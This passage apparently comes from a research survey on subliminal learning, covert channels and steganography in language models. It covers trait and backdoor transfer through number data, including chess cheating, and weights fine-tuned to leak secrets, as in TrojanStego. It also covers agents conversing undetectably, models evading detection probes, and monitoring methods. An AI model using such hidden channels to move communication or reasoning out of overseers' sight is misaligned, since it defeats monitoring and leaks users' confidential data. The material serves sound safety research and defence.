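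The theorem assumes that both models start from the same or nearly the same weights, and it covers a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore calls it a local statement, which does not guarantee that the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction over a long training run. The theorem also does not directly cover a teacher that is only instructed to love owls, because an instruction changes no weights, so Δ is zero. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also observed transfer from teachers that acquired their trait through training.

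Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps. They used a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, which had the same initial weights as the teacher, learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, students recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, compared with 10 per cent by chance, although individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

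About 78 per cent of the student's steps pointed towards better digit recognition, but only slightly. The average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small component in that direction from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the theorem's mechanism causes the transfer in that network. Language models are far larger, and researchers still disagree about how transfer happens in them.

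### Token entanglement

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that the signal arises in the model's output layer. That layer has a fixed vector for each token, and a token's score depends on how well its vector matches the model's current internal vector. These vectors typically have a few thousand dimensions, but there may be over 100,000 tokens. The tokens therefore cannot all have independent directions, just as three arrows on a sheet of paper cannot all be at right angles to each other.

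Some unrelated tokens become entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises that of another. The forum post *Was it owl a dream* re-examines this idea and describes how Zur and colleagues found number tokens that became more probable when they told a model to love a certain animal. On this account, a teacher model told to love owls writes certain numbers slightly too often, and a student model that learns to write those numbers also becomes more likely to write "owl".

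*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) offers direct evidence that entanglement can carry a preference. The researchers gave a teacher a favourite digit and trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. They then replaced the digit's output vector in the student with vectors that overlapped to varying degrees with those of neighbouring tokens. The preference did not appear when there was no overlap, and its effect on the scores generally grew as the overlap increased. But this was an easy case for the theory, since the trait was a number and 36 of the digit's 40 nearest neighbours were number tokens.

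The theory explains animal preferences less well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Simon Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer when they trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal. The paper adds that a student that prefers cats never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. If training had simply made the word more probable, the student should sometimes give that answer.

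Schrodi and colleagues instead located the signal in what they call divergence tokens, the few tokens in a text that teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Nief and colleagues report that ignoring these tokens during training eliminated the effect. These findings locate the signal but do not explain how a student acquires a preference from it.

Part of the dispute is about what "entanglement" means. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four claims: that the probabilities of an animal and a number rise together, that their output vectors are similar, that an observer can read the animal from the model's internal state, and that this state controls the answer. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. The study also traced an odd result in two Qwen models to their tokenizers, which split numbers into several tokens.

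### A shift in the model's internal vectors

Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal vectors. In their account, telling the teacher to love cats affects it much as adding such a vector would. The resulting shift in the teacher's internal vectors slightly changes which numbers it writes, and a student can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift. Because the shift also affects answers about animals, the student acquires the preference for cats too.

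The teacher's vector is the average difference between its internal activity with the instruction and without it. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote numbers stopped nearly all of the preference from passing to the student. Adding the vector without the instruction was enough to pass the preference on. Undoing the learned shift in the student removed over half of the effect, so a single vector explains much but not all of the transfer.

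This account helps predict which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on a Qwen model, and the more often a vector made the model name an animal, the more often students acquired a preference for it. For four animals, including rabbits and giraffes, the vector had no effect and the preference did not transfer. The account also explains why the base model matters, since different models represent the same idea with different vectors. Adding OLMo's own vector for a trait made OLMo better at predicting numbers written by an OLMo teacher with that trait, but worse at predicting a Qwen teacher's numbers.

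Dubiński and colleagues found that a student model can acquire abilities from a teacher that a single steering vector cannot fully reproduce. They generated a small random network that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a teacher to imitate it. The teacher's outputs explained 92 per cent of the variation in the correct results. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests explained 38 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the best simple linear formula. A steering vector fitted directly to the task did about as well as the student on whole numbers, but on values halfway between them it explained 11 per cent, while the student explained 29 per cent.

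As is common in distillation, the researchers gave this student both the text and the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 candidates for each token. A student trained only on the chosen tokens learned to answer with four numbers, but they were no better than always giving the average.

Another explanation is statistical and does not depend on how a model works internally. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, notes on a lecture by Abhishek Shetty at MIT, Syla and Li (2026) argue that many weak correlations add up. Suppose an instruction to love owls makes each of 10,000 number sequences 1 per cent more probable. The whole set then becomes about 10⁴³ times more probable, so training on it strongly favours a model that behaves as if it had the instruction. The theory also assumes that text has similar effects on different models, which implies that traits should often pass between them. In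 the number experiments, they mostly do not.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) provide evidence in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the signal depends on details of the weights that have nothing to do with meaning. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

### When traits transfer

The original study found strong effects in OpenAI's models but less consistent effects in open models. Nief and colleagues suspected that LoRA was responsible. This method of fine-tuning saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, whereas the smallest LoRA addition, with a "rank" of 1, has 8,000. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared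 with full fine-tuning, and concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had trained every rank with the same step size, which was much too small for the lowest ranks. With the best step size for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher told to love cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned one. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

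New examples increase transfer more than repetition does. Higher-rank students that trained 40 times on 10,000 sequences still showed less transfer than students that trained twice on 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can easily memorise a small dataset, but that with a large one it is easier to learn the preference that shaped the data. More data also resolved another disagreement, over whether transfer requires a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Blank and colleagues had concluded that it does, but Feng and colleagues achieved transfer with plain gradient descent on 100,000 different sequences.

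The effect can also depend on the student's system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf, and the system prompt during training introduced the student as ChatGPT. After training, the student named wolves 97.9 per cent of the time with the same prompt, but 0.9 per cent of the time with a prompt that introduced it as Qwen. A tester who used a different system prompt from the trainer could easily miss the trait.

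Results also vary between models. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used instructions to bias the teacher and found a meaningful effect in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, although Blank and colleagues did. Feng and colleagues observed weak transfer between different base models with numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that a related effect in ordinary text crossed model families and survived 11 defences applied to the data. Later work, which Feng and colleagues support, attributes that result to faint traces of meaning left in the text, so it may be a different phenomenon.

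### More complex traits

According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits, and called for research on more complex ones. Morgulis and Hewitt found that an opinion involving several things and how they relate, such as a belief that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer from a teacher that had only an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues had more success with teachers that they had trained or steered:

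| What the teacher did | Teacher | Student | Comparison | What the student learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training | Text |
| Answered in French only under a set condition | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% when the condition was absent | Token probabilities |
| Cheated in a chess task | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training | Token probabilities |

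The letter-counting score is higher than the 44.1 per cent in the controlled comparison because the researchers trained only the attention weights, which is unusual in practice. In the last two experiments, the students trained only on number sequences.

The French result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt meets a certain condition. A backdoor is harder to pass on than a simple preference because the student has to learn both the behaviour and the condition. The French backdoor also transferred through plain text, but that took 50 times as much data, and the rate peaked at 17 per cent before falling to 8.5 per cent.

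The chess task comes closest to a realistic safety problem. The model plays against a chess program that it can beat only by cheating, for example by altering the record of the board. The researchers tested each student on only 64 games. All three students of the cheating teacher cheated in at least half of their games, while control students, trained on numbers from the original model or from models with random steering vectors, cheated in at most 7.3 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, but do not claim to know how often it happens in commercial training.

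### Countermeasures

The simplest precaution is to use a teacher and student with different base models, which prevents most transfer in the number experiments. However, Kitkana and Arora note that distillation often works better when the student starts from the teacher's weights.

Filtering is less promising, since the standard experiment already removes everything except numbers. Zur and colleagues suggested also removing improbable tokens, which are most often entangled. This would probably not be enough, because Schrodi and colleagues found that other tokens carry the trait too.

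Feng and colleagues found that another possible defence, limiting how far training can move the student from its original weights, makes the problem worse. Students with a LoRA rank of 256 barely acquired the preference from 10,000 sequences, but acquired it strongly when the researchers penalised large changes to the weights.

Liminal training keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early on, then gradually relaxes the constraint. Its developers reported that it suppressed transfer in small language models. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, it only delayed the effect, and students still recognised 49 per cent of digits, compared with 55 per cent without it. Removing the part of each training step that points towards the trait worked, but this requires knowing which trait to look for.

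Hadley and Gultepe propose auditing data before training a model on it. They found that the direction in which the data would push a model correlates with the steering vector used on the teacher, so an auditor who suspects a particular trait could check the data for it. Feng and colleagues point out that the same data can have little effect in one training set-up and a strong effect in another, so an audit needs to consider the set-up as well as the data. They also recommend asking a trained model everyday questions as well as direct ones. Many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in ordinary conversation.

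### Weights as a storage channel

Someone can also deliberately store data in a network's weights. A network with more weights than its task needs can do the task equally well with many settings of those weights, and the choice among them can carry information. Suppose a task requires only that two weights add up to 10. The pairs 1 and 9, 2 and 8, and so on up to 8 and 2 all work. Whoever trains the model can convey three bits by choosing one of these eight pairs, as with Lampson's bill.

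*Co(ve)rtex* (Al Mamun, Zaree and colleagues, 2023) estimated the storage space in a network by removing weights until performance suffered. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23.5 million weights, could lose up to 95 per cent of them and still recognise handwritten digits almost as well. LeNet-5, which has 61,000 weights, could lose more than half. The number of removable weights sets the upper limit on storage when the sender and receiver can both access the weights directly. Using more weights than this gradually damages the model's normal performance.

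The researchers focused mainly on a harder case, a modern version of Lampson's confinement problem. A training service handles a customer's confidential data on machines with no outside connection, but the finished model later answers questions from the public. In their experiments, the sender could not set the weights directly and the receiver could not inspect them, although the two had agreed in advance how to store and retrieve the data. The researchers still recovered about 900,000 random digits, by their estimate roughly 300 kilobytes, from a ResNet-50 trained to classify small photographs. When the training data also had to look ordinary, the total fell to just over 25,000 digits.

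These figures measure how much information is stored in one model, so they are not comparable with a capacity in bits per second. They also come from image classifiers and do not show how much spare storage capacity language models have, because language models have far more weights but also far more to learn.

More recent experiments show that a language model's weights can absorb arbitrary content from data that appears unrelated to it. In *Beyond Owls*, word lists and everyday answers partly conveyed a random network that had no connection with them. Blank and colleagues found that student models also learned random steering vectors, which changed their internal activity without producing any recognisable trait. A test of behaviour alone could miss such a change. Neither study measured how much data a sender could store this way.

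### Accidental transfer and deliberate messages

In *Co(ve)rtex*, one person chooses the data and another knows how to retrieve it, so the weights serve as a covert channel. Subliminal learning is more like a side channel, because nothing in these experiments suggests that the teacher writes its numbers to influence a student. Syla and Li warn against thinking of the models as encrypting and decrypting a message. The experiments with random steering vectors support this view, since a teacher steered by a random vector has no trait to communicate and the student learns the vector anyway.

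*Phantom Transfer* is an intermediate case. A person deliberately uses training data to give a model an attitude, but training changes how the model behaves without the model reading a message.

To send a signal through training data, a model would have to predict that its output will train another model and choose output that has the intended effect. The receiver would also have to recognise the result. None of these studies tested whether models can do this. A direct test would compare what a teacher model writes when it is told that its text will train a copy of itself with what it writes when it is not told this.

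## Proofs and experiments on messages hidden in text

A single answer from a language model can carry a message in its choice of words, with no training data involved. Cryptographers have proved how well such messages can be hidden if certain assumptions hold, and researchers have measured how closely real programs and models meet those assumptions.

### How much a choice of words can carry

Suppose a model gives four tokens a probability of one quarter each. A sender and a receiver who both know these probabilities can agree that the tokens stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11. The sender then writes the token that matches the next two bits of the message. The entropy of the choice is also two bits:

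$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = 2.$$

If the sender encrypts the message first, its bits look like coin tosses, and each token still appears a quarter of the time.

Most choices are less even. If one token has a probability of 97 per cent and three others have 1 per cent each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. A sender who hid two bits in each such choice would write an unlikely token three-quarters of the time instead of 3 per cent of the time, and the text would soon look odd. Entropy is therefore the most information that a choice can carry, on average, if the tokens keep their normal frequencies.

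Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *L² · M = C² Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, measured this limit for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an early open model. They had it write 2,200 responses to a request for a humorous story in the style of Shakespeare, and recorded the probabilities for about a million tokens. The average entropy was 1.15 bits per token. For about 40 per cent of tokens it was zero, because only one candidate remained after the software discarded the improbable ones. At the average rate, 1,000 tokens could hide at most 1,150 bits, or about 144 characters at eight bits each. The figures would differ for other tasks and settings, and a contract summary probably leaves less freedom than a comic story.

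A hidden message can still be longer than the entropy limit seems to allow. In *LLMs Can Hide Text in Other Text of the Same Length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2026) used open models with 8 billion parameters to hide one meaningful text inside another of equal length. They say a post praising a political leader could hide harsh criticism of the same leader. The limit still holds because a model can also predict much of the hidden text, which therefore contains far less information than its length suggests.

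### Cachin's definition

In 1983 Simmons described the problem of hidden messages as a story about two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. A warden reads all their letters and will put them in solitary confinement if he finds a code. Encryption would hide the plan but reveal that they have a secret, so they need letters that look ordinary.

Christian Cachin, a cryptographer, turned the story into a mathematical definition in 1998. Let *C* be the distribution of ordinary letters, which he called covertext, and *S* the distribution of letters with hidden messages, or stegotext. He measured security by the relative entropy between them:

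$$D(C \,\|\, S) = \sum_x C(x) \log_2 \frac{C(x)}{S(x)}.$$

The smaller the relative entropy, the less any warden can learn by examining the letters, even with unlimited computing power. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the definition that a system is perfectly secure if the relative entropy is zero, meaning the two distributions are identical.

For example, suppose ordinary text uses two synonyms equally often. If the sender's text uses them in a ratio of 60 to 40, the relative entropy is 0.029 bits per choice. At 51 to 49, it is 0.0003 bits. These amounts add up over independent choices, so a bias that nobody could notice in one short text may become obvious over thousands of them.

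Gaure and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the sender must keep the difference between the two distributions below about 1/√*N* to escape detection by a warden who collects *N* tokens. This limit is 1 per cent for 10,000 tokens and 0.1 per cent for a million.

They also tested a simple program that replaced the model's random choices with the bits of a message. The program could hide more bits by departing further from the normal frequencies. A statistical test given the exact model, prompt and settings found the output abnormal at rates above about 0.5 bits per token, which is less than half the entropy limit. Even at 0.46 bits per token, the results were not entirely normal. They call this test very conservative, because a real monitor would rarely know so much about how someone had produced a text.

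### What the proofs establish and assume

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, considered wardens with limited computing power. In their definition, the warden can draw as many samples of ordinary communication as it likes. It then receives either ordinary messages or messages with hidden content, and has to say which. Its advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(W) = \bigl|\Pr[W \text{ says "hidden"} \mid \text{hidden}] - \Pr[W \text{ says "hidden"} \mid \text{ordinary}]\bigr|.$$

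A warden's advantage is 0 if they guess and 1 if they are always right. The system is secure if no warden with a feasible amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage.

The main theorem is that such systems exist if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. A warden who could always detect hidden messages could therefore also break much of that cryptography. Hopper and colleagues proved a similar result for a warden who can make limited changes to messages.

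The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already share a secret key. It also requires every block of communication to be uncertain enough that no possible block has a probability of one half or more. Finally, Alice needs a perfect source of ordinary messages that she can sample independently and rewind to try again. Hopper and colleagues call this source the weakest point of their constructions, since a person asked to write the same letter twice will remember the first attempt.

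Language models largely remove that weakness, because a program can return a model to an earlier point in the text any number of times and can read the probability of every next token. But "ordinary" then means typical of that model, so the guarantee does not ensure that the text looks human-written. It also fails if the monitor expects a different model or prompt. Hopper and colleagues include the time of each message in their definition, so a delay could reveal an encoder even if its text were perfect.

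Later proofs addressed how much a perfectly secure system can hide. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) covers sources in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. As the text grows longer, the number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the source's entropy. The paper also shows that some assumptions about the source are unavoidable, because without them steganography runs into computational limits.

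In 2022 Schroeder de Witt and several colleagues used couplings to characterise all perfectly secure systems. A coupling links two random quantities without changing the distribution of either. For example, suppose a fair die shows 1, 2 or 3 whenever a fair coin lands heads, and 4, 5 or 6 whenever it lands tails. The die looks fair to anyone who sees only its rolls, but someone who knows the link can tell from each roll how the coin landed.

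*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* states two theorems. A procedure for hiding a message is perfectly secure if and only if it is a coupling between the encrypted message and the ordinary text. Among such procedures, the one that conveys the most information is the coupling with the lowest joint entropy, which leaves as little as possible to chance in pairing messages with texts. The proofs assume a shared key and exact knowledge of the distribution of ordinary text. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the practical method based on these theorems makes some errors in the message and needs too much computation to use with a full-sized vocabulary.

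Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, proved specifically for language models that a program can hide an arbitrary message in a model's response without reducing the quality of the text. Nobody without the secret key can distinguish that response from the model's normal output.

In all these results, the prisoners still have to agree on a key. *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* (Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2026) studies whether two AI agents that work for different organisations can hold a secret conversation inside an ordinary one without already sharing a key. The paper uses a form of key exchange, a procedure in which two parties who share no secret create one through messages that anybody can read. If the agents can do this within normal conversation, an overseer cannot prevent hidden communication just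 by ensuring that they start without a common key. Like all key exchange, the method depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

These theorems show what a suitable program could do, but not that a language model can run such a program internally. In most of the proofs, the sender chooses the next token, whereas a hosted model only outputs probabilities and the server samples from them. The model can force a particular token only by making it much more probable, which changes the distribution that the proofs require it to preserve.

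### Programs that use a model to hide a message

Human-written encoders can hide messages as well as the theory predicts. The range-coding paper tested its own encoder with GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B. Classifiers trained to recognise the hidden messages were right 47.8 to 50.6 per cent of the time and human readers 46.6 to 50.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All three models are old, but the security comes from leaving their probabilities unchanged rather than from any weakness in the models.

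Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Steganography Without Modification*, found that common software for running models already contains such a channel. The software draws tokens using random-looking numbers that it calculates from a starting number, the seed. With the same model, prompt and settings, the same seed always gives the same text. The seed can therefore be the message, and a receiver can recover it by finding which of about 4.3 billion possible seeds fits the text.

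The experiments covered six families of models and five kinds of text, including news, stories and computer code. When the receiver knew the prompt, it recovered all 32 bits from 300 tokens of text with up to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the model and the kind of text, in under 35 seconds on one GPU. Without the prompt, the receiver needed 600 to 800 tokens for nearly perfect accuracy, so keeping the prompt secret does not prevent it from recovering the message.

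Thirty-two bits in 300 tokens is about a tenth of a bit per token, and a longer answer carries no more bits in total because the seed has a fixed length. The channel is very hard to detect. If the sender encrypts the message, the seed looks like any other random number, and the unmodified software would produce exactly the same text from it. A monitor with the same model could also recover the seed, but could not tell from it whether anyone had chosen it deliberately.

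The channel works only if the sender can set the seed and the receiver has the unaltered text, the same model and the sampling settings. A model does not choose its own seed, so only the people or programs that run it can use the channel. The channel matters most for open models on private machines, where the sender controls the software.

### Models trained to leak

A person can also fine-tune a model's weights so that it hides information in its output without special software. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who publishes such a model as a useful tool for summaries or emails. A company runs the model on its own machines to process confidential documents, then publishes some of the output. The attacker extracts the secret from the published text. Like the customer in Lampson's original problem, the company sends the secret without knowing it.

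The researchers trained two open models with 8 billion parameters to encode a four-letter secret from the prompt in their first 32 output tokens, one bit per token. The table gives results for secrets not in the training data.

| Model | Prompts | Bits correct | Whole secret correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Seen in training | 99.2% | 87.4% |
| Llama 8B | New | 97.1% | 56.1% |
| Ministral 8B | Seen in training | 96.3% | 78.0% |
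| Ministral 8B | New | 92.1% | 59.7% |

The secret arrives intact only if all 32 bits are correct, so an error rate of a few per cent per bit corrupts a large share of messages. Taking a majority vote over three answers raised the paper's main result from 87 per cent to over 97 per cent. The secret also carries less than 32 bits of information, because there are only 456,976 four-letter combinations, or about 18.8 bits.

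The leak damaged the writing. Three annotators, who knew that some texts came from a compromised model, identified single texts correctly by majority vote about 80 per cent of the time. When they compared a compromised text with a clean one, they were right 86 to 91 per cent of the time. Odd spelling and capital letters made many compromised texts recognisable. Real users would not know to look for a compromised model, but these results are far from the undetectability in the proofs. The models also became worse at following precise instructions, and scores on one benchmark fell by up to 55 per cent.

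Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, showed that a simple classifier could learn the entire TrojanStego code from examples. They replaced it with a code based on the vectors the model uses to represent tokens, which was harder for an outsider to work out and often easier for the model to learn. With one training method, the new code raised the share of secrets that arrived whole from 24 to 43 per cent for Ministral 8B and from 9 to 19 per cent for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A larger model was therefore not automatically better at leaking secrets, although the researchers gave this one less training data.

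*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* reports a much higher rate. Its model hides random 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token, with 12.8 per cent of the bits wrong. Rewording the text destroyed the message. A classifier that examined features of the text scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, but one that saw the model's scores for every possible token reached 1. This agrees with the point about forcing tokens, because a model that does its own encoding has to distort its probabilities even if the words look natural. Monitors of hosted models seldom see those scores, but the operator could record them.

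*StegoBench* tested 18 published methods of hiding messages and found that fine-tuning succeeds in teaching a model a method when the model can encode the message by choosing individual tokens separately. Its strongest evidence comes from methods that replace one word with another.

### Models that receive only instructions

To hide a message in text, a model without special training must plan the message and the cover text at the same time. Zolkowski and colleagues tested whether models can do this in 2025 by giving one model a message to hide and asking another to recover it. Later researchers cite the results as evidence that current models have only early, limited skills in steganography.

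*NEST* (2026) concerns hidden reasoning more than hidden messages. It found that the 34 models studied managed only the simplest forms of such reasoning on toy tasks, though they were improving.

*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* reports somewhat better results for hidden messages. Commercial models told to hide messages with 24 bits of entropy did so with up to 65 per cent accuracy and mostly escaped detection. Open models that the researchers trained reached up to 60 per cent, but for messages with only 4 bits.

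Failures in such tests are hard to interpret because either the sender or the receiver may be at fault. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the two roles separately in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash an everyday request, a private message and one of six encoding rules, and collected 7,200 responses. A separate program then checked whether each response contained the message. In 168 cases, the message was there but the receiving model had failed to find it.

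The rules did not always specify how the code should appear in the text, and the models sometimes found solutions the researchers had not expected. In 706 responses, the message appeared in patterns that no rule had mentioned, such as word lengths. Gemini wrote 675 of these responses (28 per cent of its total), Claude wrote 23 and GPT wrote eight. Under one rule, Gemini recovered 331 of its own 400 messages, although the original checking program had found none of them. The researchers discovered some of these patterns only by studying the responses, so they call the finding exploratory. But the same checks found no match in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

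Models also differ greatly in how well they recover hidden messages. When all three read the same 158 texts with messages hidden in the word lengths, Gemini recovered 157, GPT 19 and Claude one. Part of the difference was in finding the hidden symbols. On a separate set of 72 texts, Claude's score rose from 5 to 57 when the researchers explained how to extract them, while GPT's rose only from 16 to 30.

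Even Gemini's success did not always mean that it had read the message faithfully. When the researchers changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini gave the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. In the one-letter tests, Gemini may have been correcting what looked like a spelling mistake, which would help it recover ordinary words but not a random password.

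In all these tests the researchers supplied the message and asked the model to hide it, so the tests measure ability, not inclination. The workshop version of *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* also describes scenarios in which hidden reasoning was likely but nobody asked for it, and tests for the intention to hide as well as the skill. Such scenarios are the right way to test what a model does unprompted, but they are much rarer than tests with instructions. A model acting without instructions would also need a receiver that knows its code. Experiments in which pairs of models develop a shared code under training do not show that models do so unprompted.

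### A definition based on what the reader gains

Cachin's definition compares suspicious text with ordinary text, but an auditor often has no trustworthy sample of ordinary text from a language model. To collect one, the auditor would already need to know which of the model's texts contain no hidden messages, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Nor can the auditor rely on text looking strange, since this may be a harmless result of training, and a well-hidden message looks normal.

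In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues propose looking at what readers can do with the text. Prisoners hide messages to escape, so a hidden message should eventually affect somebody's actions. The auditor gives the same text to a receiver who may know the code and to a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. Both then attempt a task the auditor has chosen.

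Let *U* be the best average score that a reader can achieve on the task without the text *Z*, and *U*(*Z*) the best score with it. The usable information in the text is the improvement, *I* = *U*(*Z*) − *U*. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's, and dividing by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised version:

$$\Delta = I_{\mathrm{rec}} - I_{\mathrm{sen}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\mathrm{sen}}}{I_{\mathrm{rec}}}.$$

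A gap of 0 means the sentinel benefits as much as the receiver, and a normalised gap of 1 means only the receiver benefits. The approach resembles g-vulnerability, which also measures the value of information by the reward it makes possible, but here the reward depends on what a particular kind of reader can decode.

In one test, the researchers trained models to track a series of coin tosses while writing code words for heads and tails. One model used four code words, another used two of those four, and a third used none. The four-word model's text raised that model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points and the two-word model's by 37, a normalised gap of 1 − 37/52 ≈ 0.29. The gap was 0.92 with the third model as sentinel, and close to zero when receiver and sentinel were the same model.

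The measure depends on the sentinel. Giving the sentinel more time to reason about the text reduced the gap, because it worked out the code words more often. If the sentinel is much weaker than the receiver, the gap can become negative, since a weak model gains more from any help. A positive gap therefore shows that this particular sentinel missed something. The text may still contain a code when the gap is zero, if both readers understand it.

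A loan experiment illustrates the second case. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, on data in which nationality determined the decision. The model learned to use a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. An untrained sentinel and the trained model both predicted the decisions from these summaries with 88 per cent accuracy, so the text was not steganographic under the definition, although someone auditing the loans for discrimination would still want to know about the difference in tone.

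The auditor must also choose the right task. When the researchers disguised the words in a solution to a maths problem but left the numbers readable, the gap was near zero for predicting the answer but large for detecting whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. An auditor who has not thought of the damaging fact will not test for it, which is the difficulty that Schroeder de Witt, a co-author of the paper, raised about strategic senders.

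To use the method, the auditor must also be able to intercept the text, replay it to both readers, and observe their responses without causing real harm. The effect must appear during the test, so the method would miss a message that the receiver saves for later. Anwar and colleagues simulated the hidden messages because they considered current models too unskilled to provide natural examples.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) objects that earlier experiments tested the gap only where one model communicates with itself, not between separate agents. It proposes comparing how a message affects the intended partner and an outsider on a task the agents already share. The auditor can then observe the partner's actions on that task and doesn't need to invent one.

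### Looking for the message inside the model

A model that leaks a secret from its prompt must carry that secret through its layers to the point where it chooses words, so Westphal, Navaie and Rosas looked for it inside the model. They argue that changes in the output are a poor sign of tampering because any fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities, and they prove that a large hidden message can fit within the usual range of such changes.

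They instead trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading the secret from a model's internal vectors. Because the secret is in the prompt, a probe may recover some of it even from a model that isn't leaking. Evidence of a leak therefore comes from better recovery in the fine-tuned model than in the original. In the later layers, the probes were up to 33 per cent more accurate in leaking models, even when the code was hard to break from the output.

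Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, tested how far this generalises. They trained five open models from four developers, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, to leak four-character secrets. They then used two kinds of probe, a linear one and a small neural network. The linear probe missed only one of the Qwen models and the network missed only Llama, so together they detected all five.

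The researchers set the threshold so that 5 per cent of tests on an unmodified model would exceed it. A company checking downloaded models would instead need to know the false-alarm rate for models fine-tuned for an honest purpose. To run the test, it would also need the weights, the original model for comparison and a good idea of what kind of secret to look for. Both studies planted short secrets in the prompt and used similar codes, so they provide little evidence about a model that selects its own messages.

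When trained further to evade the probes, all five models escaped both kinds while still passing on 58 to 79 per cent of secrets intact. The researchers restored detection in all five by testing them on prompts that varied only in topic, with a fixed sentence structure. Their explanation is that the evasive models had mixed the secret with incidental details of wording, so that neither the mixture nor the details revealed it alone, and that fixed prompts left little such detail to mix in.

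## Experiments on reasoning that the visible text does not show

A language model computes far more than it writes. It can use some of the unwritten results when it writes later tokens, and software can copy them to another model instance. Researchers have measured what models can do with these results and tested whether a model can disguise the reasoning it writes down.

### One token and the numbers behind it

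A token from a list of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, because a reader learns only which of the 100,000 the model chose. The model computes a great many numbers to make that choice. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks give the dimensions of DeepSeek V3, an open model with about 129,000 tokens on its list. For every token, each of about 60 layers produces a vector of roughly 7,000 numbers. The key-value cache is also large. Two of the Qwen3 models in *Think Before You Speak* (2026) have 36 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token:

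$$36 \times (8 + 8) \times 128 = 73{,}728 \text{ numbers per token}.$$

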